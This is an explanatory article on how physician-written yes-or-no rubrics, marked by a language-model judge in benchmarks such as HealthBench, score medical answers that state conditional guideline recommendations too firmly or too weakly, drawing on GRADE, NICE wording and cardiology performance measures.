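# How yes-or-no rubrics in medical AI benchmarks score conditional clinical advice

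## Strong and conditional recommendations, and how rubrics grade medical answers

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of health questions or conversations and a method for scoring a language model's answers. In one common design, physicians write a rubric for each conversation, which lists what a good or bad answer would contain and assigns points to each item. A second language model then marks each item as met or not met. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a prominent example.

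Medical advice does not always fit a list of yes-or-no statements. Clinical practice guidelines, in which expert panels set out how to manage a condition, contain firm instructions but also many recommendations that leave the decision partly open. A panel may suggest an operation while expecting a fair number of patients to refuse it, or write that doctors can "consider" a drug. A rubric can fairly easily catch a model that names the wrong treatment when answering a patient's question. But a model can also name the right treatment and recommend it more strongly than the panel did. Whether a rubric can catch that error depends on what panels mean by the strength of a recommendation and how much of that meaning the wording preserves.

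### Strength and certainty under GRADE

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used system for grading medical advice. An international working group has developed it since 2000. A panel that follows GRADE rates the certainty of evidence, meaning how far clinicians can trust the research behind a recommendation, as high, moderate, low or very low. (Older GRADE documents call this the quality of evidence.) The panel separately rates the strength of the recommendation, for or against the treatment, as strong or weak.

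Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, define the strength of a recommendation by what informed people would choose. A panel makes a strong recommendation when it believes that all or almost all of these people would take the recommended course, and a weak one when it believes that most would but a substantial number would not. Their example of a strong recommendation is folate before and during pregnancy, which prevents neural tube defects, costs little and has no proven adverse effects, so it is hard to imagine an informed woman refusing it. Their example of a weak one is adjuvant chemotherapy, given after the main treatment, for early breast cancer. Most women would accept it, but an appreciable number would decline because, to them, a small possible gain in survival is not worth the side effects. Readers confuse the label "weak" with weak evidence or feel free to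 ignore the advice, so many panels now write "conditional" instead.

GRADE rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation because either can be high while the other is low. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of locally advanced lung cancer that surgeons cannot remove. High-quality evidence from several randomised trials shows that radiotherapy plus chemotherapy extends life by a few months on average compared with radiotherapy alone, but adds the harms and burdens of chemotherapy. A panel may still make only a conditional recommendation, because patients will weigh a few months against those burdens differently. Conversely, when a patient on the blood thinner warfarin bleeds inside the skull, only low-quality evidence supports giving plasma or vitamin K to limit the bleeding, but a strong recommendation may be right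 because the patient's life is at stake.

*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a recent restatement of the system, generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty and makes recommendations on low-certainty evidence conditional except in special circumstances. Certainty therefore limits how strong a recommendation can be but doesn't determine its strength, so a model can report the evidence correctly and still overstate the advice. For example, an answer might tell a patient with that lung cancer that good trials support adding chemotherapy, and that he should therefore have it. The claim about the trials is accurate, but the advice is firmer than the recommendation of a panel that left the choice open.

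The strength of a recommendation also depends mainly on the balance of benefits against harms, along with costs and how much patients differ in what they value. Andrews and colleagues describe two panels that looked at the same trial of aspirin and clopidogrel in patients with diseased arteries. The panel on stroke recommended clopidogrel, saying it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money. The panel on peripheral vascular disease recommended aspirin, saying it put a high value on avoiding a large expense for a small benefit. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate, given the values each panel stated. This makes it difficult to write an answer key, and better evidence would not necessarily help, because the panels did not disagree about the evidence.

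GRADE's developers recognized a version of this scoring problem long before language models gave medical advice. Hospitals and insurers turn guidelines into performance measures, which count how often doctors do what a panel recommends. Schünemann and colleagues accept this for strong recommendations, but write that a performance indicator for conditional ones would have to check that adequate deliberation about the options took place. Andrews and colleagues write that nobody should use weak (conditional) recommendations to judge the quality of care, except to check whether clinicians gave patients the facts and helped them reach a choice that fits their values.

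A statement in a medical rubric is also a quality criterion, but it differs from a performance measure. Performance measures count the treatments patients received, and some variation in those is healthy. A rubric grades what an answer tells the patient, so it can reasonably require every answer to mention chemotherapy as an option, even if many patients will decline it. GRADE's warning applies most strongly to criteria that require the answer to recommend the treatment.

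### How panels put strength into words

Most readers of a guideline learn how strong a recommendation is from its wording. For strong recommendations, GRADE proposes "we recommend" or "clinicians should", and for conditional ones "we suggest", "clinicians might" or "we conditionally recommend". Andrews and colleagues quote an example from UpToDate, an online reference for doctors, on achalasia, a disorder in which the muscle at the bottom of the gullet fails to relax. For most healthy patients who are having an invasive procedure, "we suggest minimally invasive surgical myotomy rather than pneumatic dilatation", that is, cutting the muscle rather than stretching it with a balloon. The next sentence adds that patients who would rather avoid surgery and the acid reflux that often follows it, and who accept a higher failure rate, can reasonably choose the balloon. Both the verb "suggest" and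 the added sentence show that the recommendation is conditional, so a summary that drops both changes the advice.

NICE, which writes national guidelines for England, explained in an earlier edition of its manual that it had chosen to convey the strength of recommendations through wording alone, without GRADE's labels or symbols. Committees use "offer" when they are confident that an intervention will do more good than harm for the vast majority of patients, at an acceptable cost. They use "consider" when it will do more good than harm for most patients, but the choice depends more on what the individual values. They generally keep "must" for legal duties and for cases where ignoring the advice could have extremely serious consequences.

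Other guidelines also use "consider" for conditional recommendations. Scottish guidance in Right Decisions' *key to recommendations* contrasts "should" with "considered", and the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (2025) contrasts "clinicians should" with "clinicians can consider".

American cardiology guidelines use a finer scale, the class of recommendation. Class 1 is strong ("is recommended"), class 2a is moderate ("is reasonable"), and class 2b is weak ("may be reasonable" or "might be considered"). Class 3 covers treatments that bring no benefit or do harm. A two-grade system cannot distinguish 2a from 2b. The American Heart Association also uses more than one vocabulary. On its resuscitation site, the table *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment* equates a strong recommendation with "we recommend"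 and a weak one with "we suggest".

*Flying blind?* (2025) reviewed recommendations for monitoring ten common chronic diseases. It classed 89 of the 103 from NICE as "should", 14 as the softer "consider" and none as "must". It found no direct evidence for 39 of the "should" recommendations, so the wording of a recommendation is a poor guide to the research behind it.

These conventions work only if readers recognise the difference in wording. In *How "Should" We Write Guideline Recommendations?*, Lomotan, Michel and colleagues (2010) tested this by surveying people who had registered for the 2008 conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Of 1,332 registrants, 445 replied. They read recommendations containing 12 different terms and rated how much obligation the guideline's authors had intended, from 0 (none) to 100 (full). "Must" had a median rating of 100, with almost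 no spread, while "may" had a median of 37 and "may consider" one of 33. The other terms, including "should", fell in between, with wide and overlapping ranges. More than half of the respondents had helped to develop guidelines and only 30% provided health care, so the sample leans towards people who write recommendations. Even so, respondents clearly distinguished "must" from "may consider", which they still read as carrying some obligation.

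Practising doctors also distinguish strong from weak recommendations, but they agree much less about how to act on the weak ones. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, asked 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat under recommendations of different strength. The average was 88 for a strong positive recommendation and 46 for a weak positive one. Answers for the weak recommendation varied far more, with most physicians between 30 and 80, and a quarter of respondents felt unable to give a number. The survey used a convenience sample and asked about intentions, so the figures are rough. It is still striking that respondents would on average treat fewer than half of patients under a weak positive recommendation, because GRADE's definition implies that most informed patients would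 accept the treatment. Patients can also lose out when a recommendation is understated, and a model that hedges conditional advice until it sounds like discouragement misreports the panel's advice too.

Andrews and colleagues compared three pairs of phrases in a randomised trial, including "we recommend" with "we suggest" and "clinicians should" with "clinicians might", and found that no pair was clearly better at conveying strength. Panels also do not always match their wording to the strength of a recommendation. *Wording of American Urological Association Guideline Recommendations Does Not Signal the Strength* covers 754 recommendations from 18 documents. The modal verb was "should" in 73.9% of them and "may" in 17.6%, while only 83 (11%) were graded "conditional". Because the verb alone may mislead, anyone who turns a guideline into scoring criteria has to look up the panel's grade.

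### Why benchmarks moved to rubrics, and what HealthBench contains

The first medical tests for language models were mostly multiple-choice questions that tested recall of medical knowledge. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 open medical benchmarks, give two reasons for moving beyond these tests. The leading models have largely mastered the older question sets, so the scores no longer separate them well. Picking an option is also unlike the work people want done, such as drawing up a treatment plan from medical reports or holding an open-ended conversation with a patient. Multiple-choice tests also cannot show whether a model would state conditional advice too firmly or too timidly in its own words, because the examiner has already written the options.

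Free text is harder to grade. Warner and colleagues list the faults of older methods. Human graders are expensive. Software that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer fails when the two say the same thing in different words. Scores based on similarity of meaning can't distinguish a harmless difference from a serious one, because that takes medical knowledge. Word counting can also miss a change in the strength of a recommendation. In a long answer, changing "consider chemotherapy" to "start chemotherapy" barely affects the count. A modern language model used as a judge can in principle detect the change if it is prompted to check for it.

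OpenAI's researchers built HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the documentation of Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public implementation of the benchmark. The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion is a single statement about the answer for the judge to check, and the criteria for one conversation make up its rubric. Warner and colleagues describe the conversations as mostly patient-facing.

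Criteria that add points for things a good answer contains can be called presence criteria. Penalty criteria subtract points for things it should avoid. Inspect Evals gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin. An answer earns 7 points if it "provides safety monitoring instructions" and 6 if it addresses her fear of needles, and it loses 8 if it invents clinical information. For each criterion separately, the judge receives the conversation and the criterion and decides whether the answer meets it. The answer's score is its total points divided by the total positive points available.

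Each criterion is also labeled with the skill it tests: completeness (39% of criteria), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) or following instructions (4%). Responding under uncertainty is one of the largest of the seven conversation themes, with 1,071 conversations, but no skill label covers the strength of advice. A physician who wanted to reward appropriately firm advice would have to write that into a criterion, perhaps under accuracy or communication quality.

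Suppose the rubric for the breast cancer recommendation contains the presence criterion "recommends adjuvant chemotherapy", worth 5 points. One answer tells the woman that she should have chemotherapy. Another tells her that most women in her position choose it, that the gain in survival is small and the side effects can be serious, and that declining would be reasonable. The second answer is much closer to what the panel meant. The judge will mark the criterion as met for the first answer, but may not for the second, depending on how strictly it reads "recommends". Even if both pass, they earn the same 5 points. A panel that writes "consider" has chosen a position between yes and no, but the judge can only mark a criterion as met or not met. Models do make the error of being too firm. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5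 Responses*, found GPT-5's wording suitably calibrated for 86.4% of strong recommendations but only 33.3% of weak ones.

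## How a HealthBench score is computed

The model under test reads a conversation that ends with a user's message and writes the next reply. The judge then checks the reply against each criterion, such as "recommends adjuvant chemotherapy", in a separate call that returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. One conversation can take 10 to 20 of these calls, according to Inspect Evals. The verdicts together make up the reply's score, but the judge never adds up points or sees the whole rubric, so it can't weigh one criterion against another.

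HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, but other teams often substitute a different model, and the choice affects the score. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three judges mark the same answers from 20 models to the benchmark's 610 mental health conversations. The judges ranked the models almost identically but were not equally strict. The average score was 0.524, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 0.077 above it while GPT-4.1 marked 0.032 below. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

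### From verdicts to a total

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, write the calculation in two stages. Criterion *j* in the rubric for conversation *i* has a point value *w*, which runs from −10 to 10 and is never zero. The verdict *z* is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the conversation is:

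$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

Penalties count in the top line but not in the bottom one, which is the most an answer could earn. The model's overall score is the mean over all *N* conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1:

$$S = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right)\right)$$

A conversation from the benchmark's hard subset shows how a penalty works. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, tested their own clinical assistant, DR. INFO, on it. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed. The team has given clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still falling. Ravichandran and colleagues show four criteria and the verdicts on the assistant's answer:

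| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | false | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | true | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | true | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives specific dosing | +8 | false | 0 |

On these four criteria the answer gets −3 of a possible 25 points, a score of −0.12. Had it opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have earned 17 points, or 0.68. That one sentence changes the score by 0.80 because the rubric counts the same advice twice, once as a presence criterion and once as a penalty criterion. The rubric also leaves little room for partial credit. In the last row, the answer earned none of the 8 points because it gave no figure, although it recommended factor replacement and discussed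 adjusting the dose.

No answer can score above 1, so only the lower limit in the formula ever changes a result. Flathers and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, scored exactly 0.000 on 119 hard mental health conversations, with a confidence interval of 0.000 to 0.000. Its average was almost certainly negative before the lower limit raised it to zero.

The result also depends on when scores are clipped. The standard procedure allows negative scores for single conversations and clips only the mean. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode clips each answer's score before averaging. If one answer scores −0.12 and another 0.68, the standard mean is 0.28, but clipping each answer first gives 0.34. Clipping first can raise the result but never lower it. If they scored DR. INFO this way, its total isn't strictly comparable with the published scores they compare it to.

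Every conversation counts equally, however long its rubric, so the value of a point varies between conversations. A 5-point criterion is worth a fifth of a conversation's score if the rubric's positive points add up to 25, and a twentieth if they add up to 100. Likewise, an 8-point penalty lowers the score much more under a short rubric than under a long one. The formula does not take the length of the answer into account.

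### What the judge's instructions require

Flathers and colleagues reprint the judge's instructions word for word, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) print a nearly identical version in *GenRubric*. The judge fills in only two fields, an explanation and a true-or-false verdict, although the instructions open with a request to score the last reply "on how well it follows the rubric item", which suggests a graded score.

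When a criterion has several parts, the judge must return true only if the answer meets every one. Physicians can therefore attach a condition to a piece of advice. Under the criterion "explains that chemotherapy is an option and that declining it is reasonable", an answer that presents chemotherapy as the only sensible course would earn zero. So would an answer that describes the option fairly but doesn't mention declining it.

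The one exception to this rule is that an answer doesn't need to include everything on a list introduced with "such as", "for example" or "including". The instructions give the example of a criterion that requires the answer to state that iron supplements can upset the stomach and gut, "such as" by causing nausea, vomiting or constipation. An answer that mentions only cramps still passes, although cramps are not on the list.

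The exception could easily make optional something a physician meant to require. For example, a physician might write "explains the treatment options, including the choice to decline chemotherapy" and consider the choice to decline essential. A judge that follows the instructions can treat that choice as one example among several and pass an answer that leaves it out. Replacing "including" with "and" would make it compulsory.

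For a penalty criterion, the judge should return "true" if the answer has the fault described, regardless of the answer's overall quality. If the criterion is "is overly verbose" and the answer is concise, the correct verdict is "false" and the answer loses no points. A judge can easily get this wrong by returning "true" because the answer is good.

The instructions use the words "should", "may" and "consider" only to describe the judge's own task, as in "you should consider all of them". They contain no rule for reading these words in a criterion or a medical answer. The judge gets no guidance on whether "you could consider chemotherapy" meets a criterion that begins with "recommends", or on whether "you must have chemotherapy" meets one that begins with "suggests".

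The examples all involve clear-cut cases, so they don't fill the gap. In one, the criterion is that the answer tells the user to go to hospital if unconscious, but the answer tells the user to stay at home. In another, the answer correctly states that smoking is bad for you. None shows an answer that recommends the right action too firmly or too weakly. Two judges could follow every instruction and still disagree about such an answer.

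Later projects have changed the judge's instructions. *APTER* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, has the judge mark all the criteria for an answer in one call. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes one prompt for marking a single criterion and another for marking several at once. Shi and colleagues cut the instructions to a few lines, dropping the rules on multi-part criteria and on "such as". Chen and colleagues add a sentence telling the judge to check only whether the answer matches the criterion's description, whether the points are positive or negative. *APTER*, Shi and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all keep or expand the rule on penalties, but none adds a rule on the strength of advice.

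The judge also sees each criterion's point value, which the program places in brackets before the criterion's text. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan, documents this format. The judge needs to know whether the value is positive or negative to apply the rule on penalties, but the instructions give no purpose for its size. A judge could conceivably be stricter about a 10-point criterion than a 2-point one.

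There is weak evidence that a criterion's points affect the judge's verdict on it. Hisada and colleagues had the same judge grade identical answers under the translated original rubrics and under versions that Japanese physicians had revised. The two gradings differed on 7.3% of verdicts where neither the text nor the points had changed, which is the judge's ordinary inconsistency, and on 51.8% where the points had changed. In principle, new points shouldn't alter whether an answer does what the criterion describes. But the physicians changed the points of only 14 criteria and also edited the wording of some of these, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the points. Regrading the same answers after changing only the points would be a simple test.

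### Axes, themes and consensus criteria

HealthBench calls its five skill labels axes. Ravichandran and colleagues describe what each one tests, and the shares come from Inspect Evals:

| Axis | Share of criteria | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% | Whether the answer includes all the essential information |
| Accuracy | 33% | Whether the answer is correct and signals uncertainty where the evidence is unclear |
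| Context awareness | 16% | Whether the answer fits the user's role, region and earlier messages, and asks for missing details |
| Communication quality | 8% | Whether the answer is clear, well organised and suitably technical |
| Instruction following | 4% | Whether the answer does what the user asked without compromising safety |

The largest axis, completeness, measures whether information is present, and an answer can usually satisfy it however firmly it words the advice. Accuracy is more relevant to the problem because it covers uncertainty about the evidence. But an answer can overstate advice even when sound trials support it and there is no such uncertainty to signal, as in the earlier lung cancer example.

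Inspect Evals can calculate a separate score for each axis by applying the same formula to the criteria with that label. Its worked example, the woman who is afraid of starting insulin, only illustrates the method, and the point values shouldn't be read as benchmark data. Some of the example's criteria are labeled "safety", which is not one of the five axes, and "diabetes" is not a HealthBench theme.

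The seven themes classify whole conversations by situation. The largest, global health, has 1,097 conversations and tests whether a model adapts its advice to local resources and diseases. Responding under uncertainty is almost as large. Expertise-tailored communication (919) covers the difference between talking to a patient and to a professional. In the 594 context-seeking conversations, the user has left out something important and the model should ask for it. The other themes are emergency referrals (482), health data tasks such as summarising notes (477) and response depth (360), which means giving the right amount of detail.

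HealthBench's theme for responding under uncertainty is labeled "hedging" in its data files. Ravichandran and colleagues describe it as testing whether the model expresses uncertainty when the clinical situation is ambiguous or the evidence is weak. In their example, a user demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. A good answer hedges because nobody could know the cause. The theme does not necessarily cover conditional recommendations, which can call for open wording even when the diagnosis is certain and the trials are sound.

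HealthBench has two kinds of criteria, which differ in how many physicians supported them. The 34 consensus criteria describe important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, and the benchmark reuses them across conversations. One example from Ravichandran and colleagues is that a referral to emergency care must appear early and clearly. At least one positive consensus criterion applies in 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote nearly all the other criteria for a single conversation each.

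A consensus criterion has to work in hundreds of conversations, so it can't name a drug or quote a guideline. At most, it can require suitable hedging in general terms. Only criteria written for a single conversation can specify whether an answer should "offer" or "consider" a particular treatment, and these aren't backed by the same agreement among physicians.

Some of the conversation-specific criteria also contain plain mistakes. Hisada and colleagues found that more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion was the unfinished sentence "Uses heavily technical terms like." Another took away 8 points for telling a user what to do while emergency services were arriving, which is good advice. Hisada and colleagues did not choose their 79 conversations at random, so their finding doesn't show how common such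 errors are in the whole benchmark.

### What the points measure

A criterion's point value represents its importance. Under the design rules of *PanCanBench* (2026), a similar benchmark on pancreatic cancer, rubric writers assign up to 10 points according to an item's "clinical and informational importance" and can deduct up to 10 for wrong or misleading content. They also avoid partial credit whenever possible. Chen and colleagues call the points in a rubric an "importance weight". The Japanese physicians changed points in HealthBench's rubrics to reflect clinical priorities.

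A criterion's points reflect its importance in the conversation, which can differ from the strength of the recommendation. Chemotherapy may be the most important subject to raise with a woman who has just had surgery for early breast cancer, so a physician could reasonably give it 9 points even though the recommendation is conditional. Folate is strongly recommended in pregnancy, but a reminder to take it might earn only 2 or 3 points in a conversation about morning sickness, because the user asked about something else.

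A physician cannot show that a recommendation is conditional by giving it fewer points. If "recommends adjuvant chemotherapy" drops from 9 points to 3, an answer that insists on the treatment still earns as much as any other answer that meets the criterion. The change only means that an answer loses fewer points for leaving chemotherapy out. That is a poor result for a treatment that most informed patients would choose, because the panel wants doctors to discuss it.

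A criterion can account for how firmly advice is stated only through its wording. Hisada and colleagues reprint part of a real HealthBench rubric that shows how this can work and how it can go wrong. A breastfeeding mother with postpartum depression asks when to take her sertraline, an antidepressant, so that she feels less groggy. One criterion deducts 8 points if the answer suggests that changes to the medication schedule "always require" seeing a healthcare provider first. The word "always" makes this a penalty for overly firm advice.

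Another criterion in the same rubric awards 7 points for suggesting "the possibility of" splitting or skipping a dose if fatigue builds up. A third deducts 10 points for recommending such changes without advising the mother to consult her psychiatrist first. An answer that suggests splitting the dose and doesn't mention the psychiatrist could meet both criteria and lose 3 points overall. The grading would not reveal this conflict, because the judge marks each criterion in a separate call. When Hisada and colleagues revised the rubric, one reviewing physician warned that stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse. The team changed the 7-point reward to a 10-point penalty.

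## How "should consider" becomes a required point

Before a judge can grade an answer against a guideline, a physician has to rewrite the guideline's advice as a statement about the answer, and the rewriting can change the advice. Suppose a panel writes "consider drug D". A physician preparing a rubric might turn this into "recommends drug D", "mentions drug D as an option", or "presents drug D as optional and says what the choice depends on". Each is a plausible paraphrase, and a physician in a hurry could write any of them without noticing that they test different things. The first tests adherence, meaning whether the answer advises what the guideline advises. The second tests only whether D appears in the answer. The third tests calibration of wording, meaning whether the answer advises D about as firmly as the panel did.

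The verbs in real rubrics don't seem to follow a system. In the haemophilia conversation from HealthBench, one criterion requires the answer to "mention" fluid resuscitation and another requires it to "recommend" factor replacement. A bleeding patient whose blood pressure is falling needs fluids, so the physician probably didn't choose "mention" to mark weaker advice.

Guidelines lose some detail even before anyone paraphrases them. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI should learn from data on how treated patients fared, because guidelines and similar texts are fairly coarse and often mask both uncertainty and differences between patients. "Consider" is one of the few words in a guideline that still indicates those differences, so a criterion that replaces it with "recommends" removes that information too.

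### Three wordings and three answers

An invented example shows how much a criterion's wording can affect a score. A rubric has 20 positive points, 7 of them for a criterion about drug D. The patient hasn't said anything that would settle whether D suits her. Answer A tells her to start D. Answer B tells her that D is an option most people in her position choose, and that the decision depends on how she weighs its benefit against its side effects. Answer C never mentions D. All three earn the other 13 points and trigger no penalties, so each scores 20/20 (1.00) if it meets the criterion about D and 13/20 (0.65) if it doesn't.

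| Wording of the 7-point criterion | A: "start D" | B: D as an option, with conditions | C: D left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recommends drug D" | 1.00 | 0.65 if the judge reads strictly | 0.65 |
| "Mentions drug D as an option" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| "Presents drug D as optional and says what the choice depends on" | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

When the criterion uses "recommends", answer B, which is closest to the panel's advice, scores no better than the answer that left the drug out, unless the judge reads the verb leniently. If the judge accepted B's wording half the time, B would average about 0.83, while A would score 1.00 every time. Even if the judge always accepted B's wording, B would only tie with A.

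Physicians also find this kind of criterion hard to mark consistently. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had three physicians mark one model's answers on 1,296 criteria, and compared each physician's marks with a reference based on the other two. Agreement averaged 0.96 for criteria about clinical calculations and 0.81 for criteria about clinical recommendations, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that a verdict on "recommends drug D" would be less dependable than one on the dose arithmetic, though the study doesn't show that the firmness of the advice caused the disagreement.

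The wording "Mentions drug D as an option" has the opposite fault. Answer A gets full marks despite being too firm, provided the judge counts "start D" as a mention. An answer that named D as an option and then advised against it would also get full marks, even though the panel leaned towards D. This wording tests neither the direction nor the strength of a conditional recommendation.

Only the longest wording ranks B first, but it gives A and C the same score even though they make different mistakes. A patient who follows A gets the treatment that most informed patients would choose, although A also recommends it to the minority who would refuse. A patient who reads C never learns that D exists. A is surely the better answer if D is cheap and mild, but C might do less harm if D is toxic and helps only slightly. The criterion can't reflect this because both answers fail it.

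The longest wording is also demanding because the judge must find every part of a criterion in the answer. An answer that calls D optional without giving a reason therefore fails along with A and C. It isn't obvious what reason would be enough. Andrews and colleagues note that a recommendation may be conditional on patients' values and preferences, the resources available, or the setting. If D's drawback is its side effects, a remark about its price arguably gives the wrong reason, but a judge could accept it as something "the choice depends on". The physician would have to name the relevant condition in the criterion to prevent this.

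Whether overstatement wins therefore depends on the criterion's wording, not on the yes-or-no format. With the same answers and the same 7 points, A can come first alone, share first place with B, or tie with C for last. But because a single yes-or-no verdict can only sort answers into two groups, one criterion can't rank A, B and C separately, however carefully a physician words it. That takes at least a second criterion or a scale with more than two grades.

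"Recommends drug D" can still be the right criterion. A guideline covers everyone with a condition, but a rubric applies to one conversation, which may supply facts the panel had to leave open. If the patient has already said that she would accept serious side effects for a small gain, and nothing else argues against D, a physician could fairly expect a good answer to recommend it. The criterion becomes a problem when the physician writes "recommends" for a conversation that lacks those facts. A judge that sees only the conversation and the criterion can't tell these cases apart, because the criterion doesn't show that the original advice was conditional.

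### An optional treatment in a real rubric

Some HealthBench criteria keep a panel's cautious wording. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reprints four of the ten criteria for a conversation in which an emergency physician asks for a detailed update on cardiac arrest guidelines. One awards 8 points for noting that vasopressin is no longer recommended as a substitute for epinephrine (adrenaline), "though it may be considered in combination with epinephrine (Class 2b)". The physician who wrote this criterion kept the panel's verb and cited the class, which is the weakest positive one in American cardiology.

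The criterion still turns an optional treatment into a required point. An answer that correctly explains that vasopressin can't replace epinephrine but doesn't mention the combination meets only half of the criterion and should earn none of the 8 points, even though a doctor may decide not to use the combination. This is defensible here because the user is a specialist who asked for detail. It would make less sense if she had asked for a quick reminder of the essential steps.

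Careful wording doesn't fully prevent overstatement either. Suppose an answer says that vasopressin can't replace epinephrine but that doctors should give the two together. Judges could disagree about whether "should give" meets a criterion containing "may be considered". A related criterion deducts 6 points only if an answer claims vasopressin alone should be used instead of epinephrine, so it wouldn't catch this error.

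### Why a high point value cannot stand in for strength

Points reflect importance and can't record strength, and the invented example shows this in numbers. If the criterion about D is worth *w* points and the other criteria are worth 13, an answer that meets it scores 1.00 and an answer that fails it scores:

$$\frac{13}{13 + w}$$

An answer that fails the criterion for D scores 0.87 if the criterion is worth 2 points, 0.65 if it is worth 7, and 0.52 if it is worth 12. Changing *w* changes the gap between answers that pass and answers that fail, but not which answers pass. If the criterion is "mentions drug D as an option", A and B tie at any weight. If it is "recommends drug D", a physician who raises the weight to 12 because the patient ought to hear about D lowers B's score to 0.52, even though B is the answer that tells her about it properly.

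The points in the cardiac arrest rubric don't match the strength of the recommendations in any case. Another criterion deducts 4 points if the answer doesn't mention waveform capnography, which measures exhaled carbon dioxide to confirm that a breathing tube is in the right place. The criterion labels this a Class 1 recommendation, the strongest kind. So an answer loses 4 points for omitting a Class 1 measure and 8 for omitting a Class 2b option. The comparison is rough, because the 8 points also cover the more important fact that vasopressin is no substitute, and one of the other six criteria may reward capnography as well.

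Guideline developers separate a recommendation's importance from its strength for a similar reason. Andrews and colleagues point out that a strong recommendation isn't necessarily a priority for health officials, who also have to consider how common the problem is, what the change would cost and how many doctors already follow the advice. They cite a NICE guideline on hip fractures that did not give high priority to a recommendation to use a metal nail inside the bone for one type of fracture, because surgeons were already doing so.

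HealthBench doesn't record the reasons for its points either. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a benchmark that generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines, criticises HealthBench because people wrote and weighted each key point without a transparent rationale for ranking one above another. A reader who sees 7 points beside drug D can't tell whether they reflect a strong recommendation, a common omission or one physician's view of the case.

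### How medicine handles conditional recommendations in performance measures

Performance measures in medicine raised the same problem. For conditional recommendations, GRADE's approach is to count good discussions instead of treatments given. Andrews and colleagues suggest decision aids, which set out the options and their likely results, as one way to help patients decide. For drug D, a measure based on discussion would check whether the doctor and patient talked about the drug, and would count a good discussion as a success even if the patient then refused it. The longest of the three wordings is similar, because it rewards B for explaining the choice.

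American cardiology relies mainly on a different rule, which restricts how a measure may be used. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association distinguish performance measures from quality measures. Performance measures are suitable for public reporting and for paying doctors or hospitals by results, while organisations use quality measures for their own improvement. Performance measures usually come from Class 1 (strong) or Class 3 (no benefit or harmful) recommendations, according to Kittleson, Breathett and colleagues (2024) in *2024 Update to the 2020 ACC/AHA Clinical Performance and Quality Measures*. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2025) describes the same basis for its performance measures on chronic coronary disease.

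Kittleson and colleagues' committee followed the guideline's classes closely when it wrote measures for SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of heart failure drugs. For patients whose hearts pump out much less blood than normal with each beat, the guideline gave these drugs a Class 1 recommendation, and the committee created a performance measure. For patients whose pumping was only mildly reduced or was preserved, the guideline gave Class 2a, and the committee created only a quality measure. By then a second randomised trial had confirmed the benefit in this second group, and the European guideline had given the drugs Class 1. The committee still wrote that the American guideline would need an update to determine whether the quality measure could become a performance measure.

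The rule can also demote an existing measure. When the two organisations revised their heart failure measures in 2020, the committee moved follow-up appointments after hospital discharge from the performance list to the quality list. It did so because the guideline classed an appointment within 7 to 14 days as a 2a recommendation, according to Healio's *ACC/AHA announce revisions to 2011 Heart Failure Measure set* (2020).

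Cardiology's solution is weaker than GRADE's in one respect, because its quality measure for SGLT2 inhibitors still concerns whether patients get the drug. The weaker class of recommendation mainly lowers the stakes. But the cardiology measures have a safeguard that rubrics lack. They exclude patients who decline the treatment, or for whom the clinician judges on objective evidence that it isn't appropriate, so a doctor doesn't lose marks for respecting a refusal.

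The newest cardiology set, on atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), combines the two approaches. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) lists 5 performance and 16 quality measures, all based on Class 1 or 3 recommendations. One quality measure is a patient-centred discussion of the benefits and risks of two strategies, restoring a normal rhythm and only controlling the heart rate. The measure concerns the discussion, not its result, so a panel can evidently recommend strongly that doctors discuss a choice while leaving the choice open.

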